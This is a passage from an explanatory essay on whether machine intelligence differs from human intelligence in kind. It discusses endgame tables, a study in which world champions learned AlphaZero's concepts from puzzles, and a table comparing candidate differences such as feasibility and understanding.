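People do understand the program, which generates the tables by working backwards from every checkmate. Its method explains why the tables are correct, but it doesn't give a person a usable reason for playing move 200. The only known reason is that the move works against every reply, and showing this may involve an enormous number of variations.

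An explanation may exist that nobody has found. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a table to defend a rook against the queen of grandmaster Walter Browne. Players considered the ending a routine win for the queen, but the table's defence was so unfamiliar that Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again a few weeks later, and won on the last permitted move. Capturing the rook takes at most 31 moves with perfect play, so Browne had learned to win but still took longer than the table would have.

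### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero's knowledge should be easier to learn than an endgame table. Its neural network has to judge positions it has never seen, so it must rely on patterns that apply to many positions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best human players could learn some of these patterns.

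The network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for combinations of these numbers that were consistently higher along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than along the lines it rejected. They treated each combination as a possible concept and kept those that passed two tests:

- An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions.
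- The concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between grandmasters.

In one example, White has the queen and rooks lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and seems to let the opponent recover, but only this plan keeps White's advantage.

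Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles based on three or four concepts, which varied between players. They first attempted a set of puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

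| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25 percent) | 24 of 51 (47 percent) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of gains and losses. With that larger error, the gain would probably still be statistically significant, though much less clearly.

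The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, and that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. They call the result a proof of concept. It is still evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. One player described an idea as "not natural" but useful, and afterwards found some of the moves that depended on it.

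The results also don't show that people could learn all of it. After the lesson, world champions still missed more than half of the puzzles, and the researchers had selected concepts that another neural network could learn from a few examples. But the players saw only a few examples of each concept, and months of practice or a good verbal explanation might have helped much more.

Other studies suggest that human and machine concepts only partly overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its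 early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but these layers might instead combine familiar concepts in ways that make each one harder to detect.

### Which differences are differences in kind

The four candidates give different answers, and they depend on different assumptions:

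| Candidate | Difference from people | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | none | the physical Church-Turing thesis, which has no proof |
| Feasibility, with a constant or polynomial advantage | degree | arithmetic |
| Feasibility, with an exponential advantage | kind, until people learn the method | proved for some restricted programs, not for people |
| Sequential depth | degree in time, though extra people may not help | a conjecture, except for simple shallow circuits |
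| Understanding | possibly kind | evidence about what people can learn |

The table omits the gap between finding and checking solutions because it is a difference between tasks, not between minds. If P differs from NP, some solutions are much harder to find than to check for every solver, including a superintelligence. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore can't establish that a superintelligence would differ in kind from people. It does make it likely that people could confirm some answers they could never have found.

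Understanding is the best candidate for a difference in kind, which Bostrom calls a difference in quality. If a superintelligence relied on ideas no human could learn, people couldn't follow its reasoning even with more time or faster computers. Complexity theory doesn't settle whether such ideas exist, because it doesn't measure what a person can grasp. In chess, people can learn some of the ideas machines use, but some forced wins still have no explanation that anyone can use.
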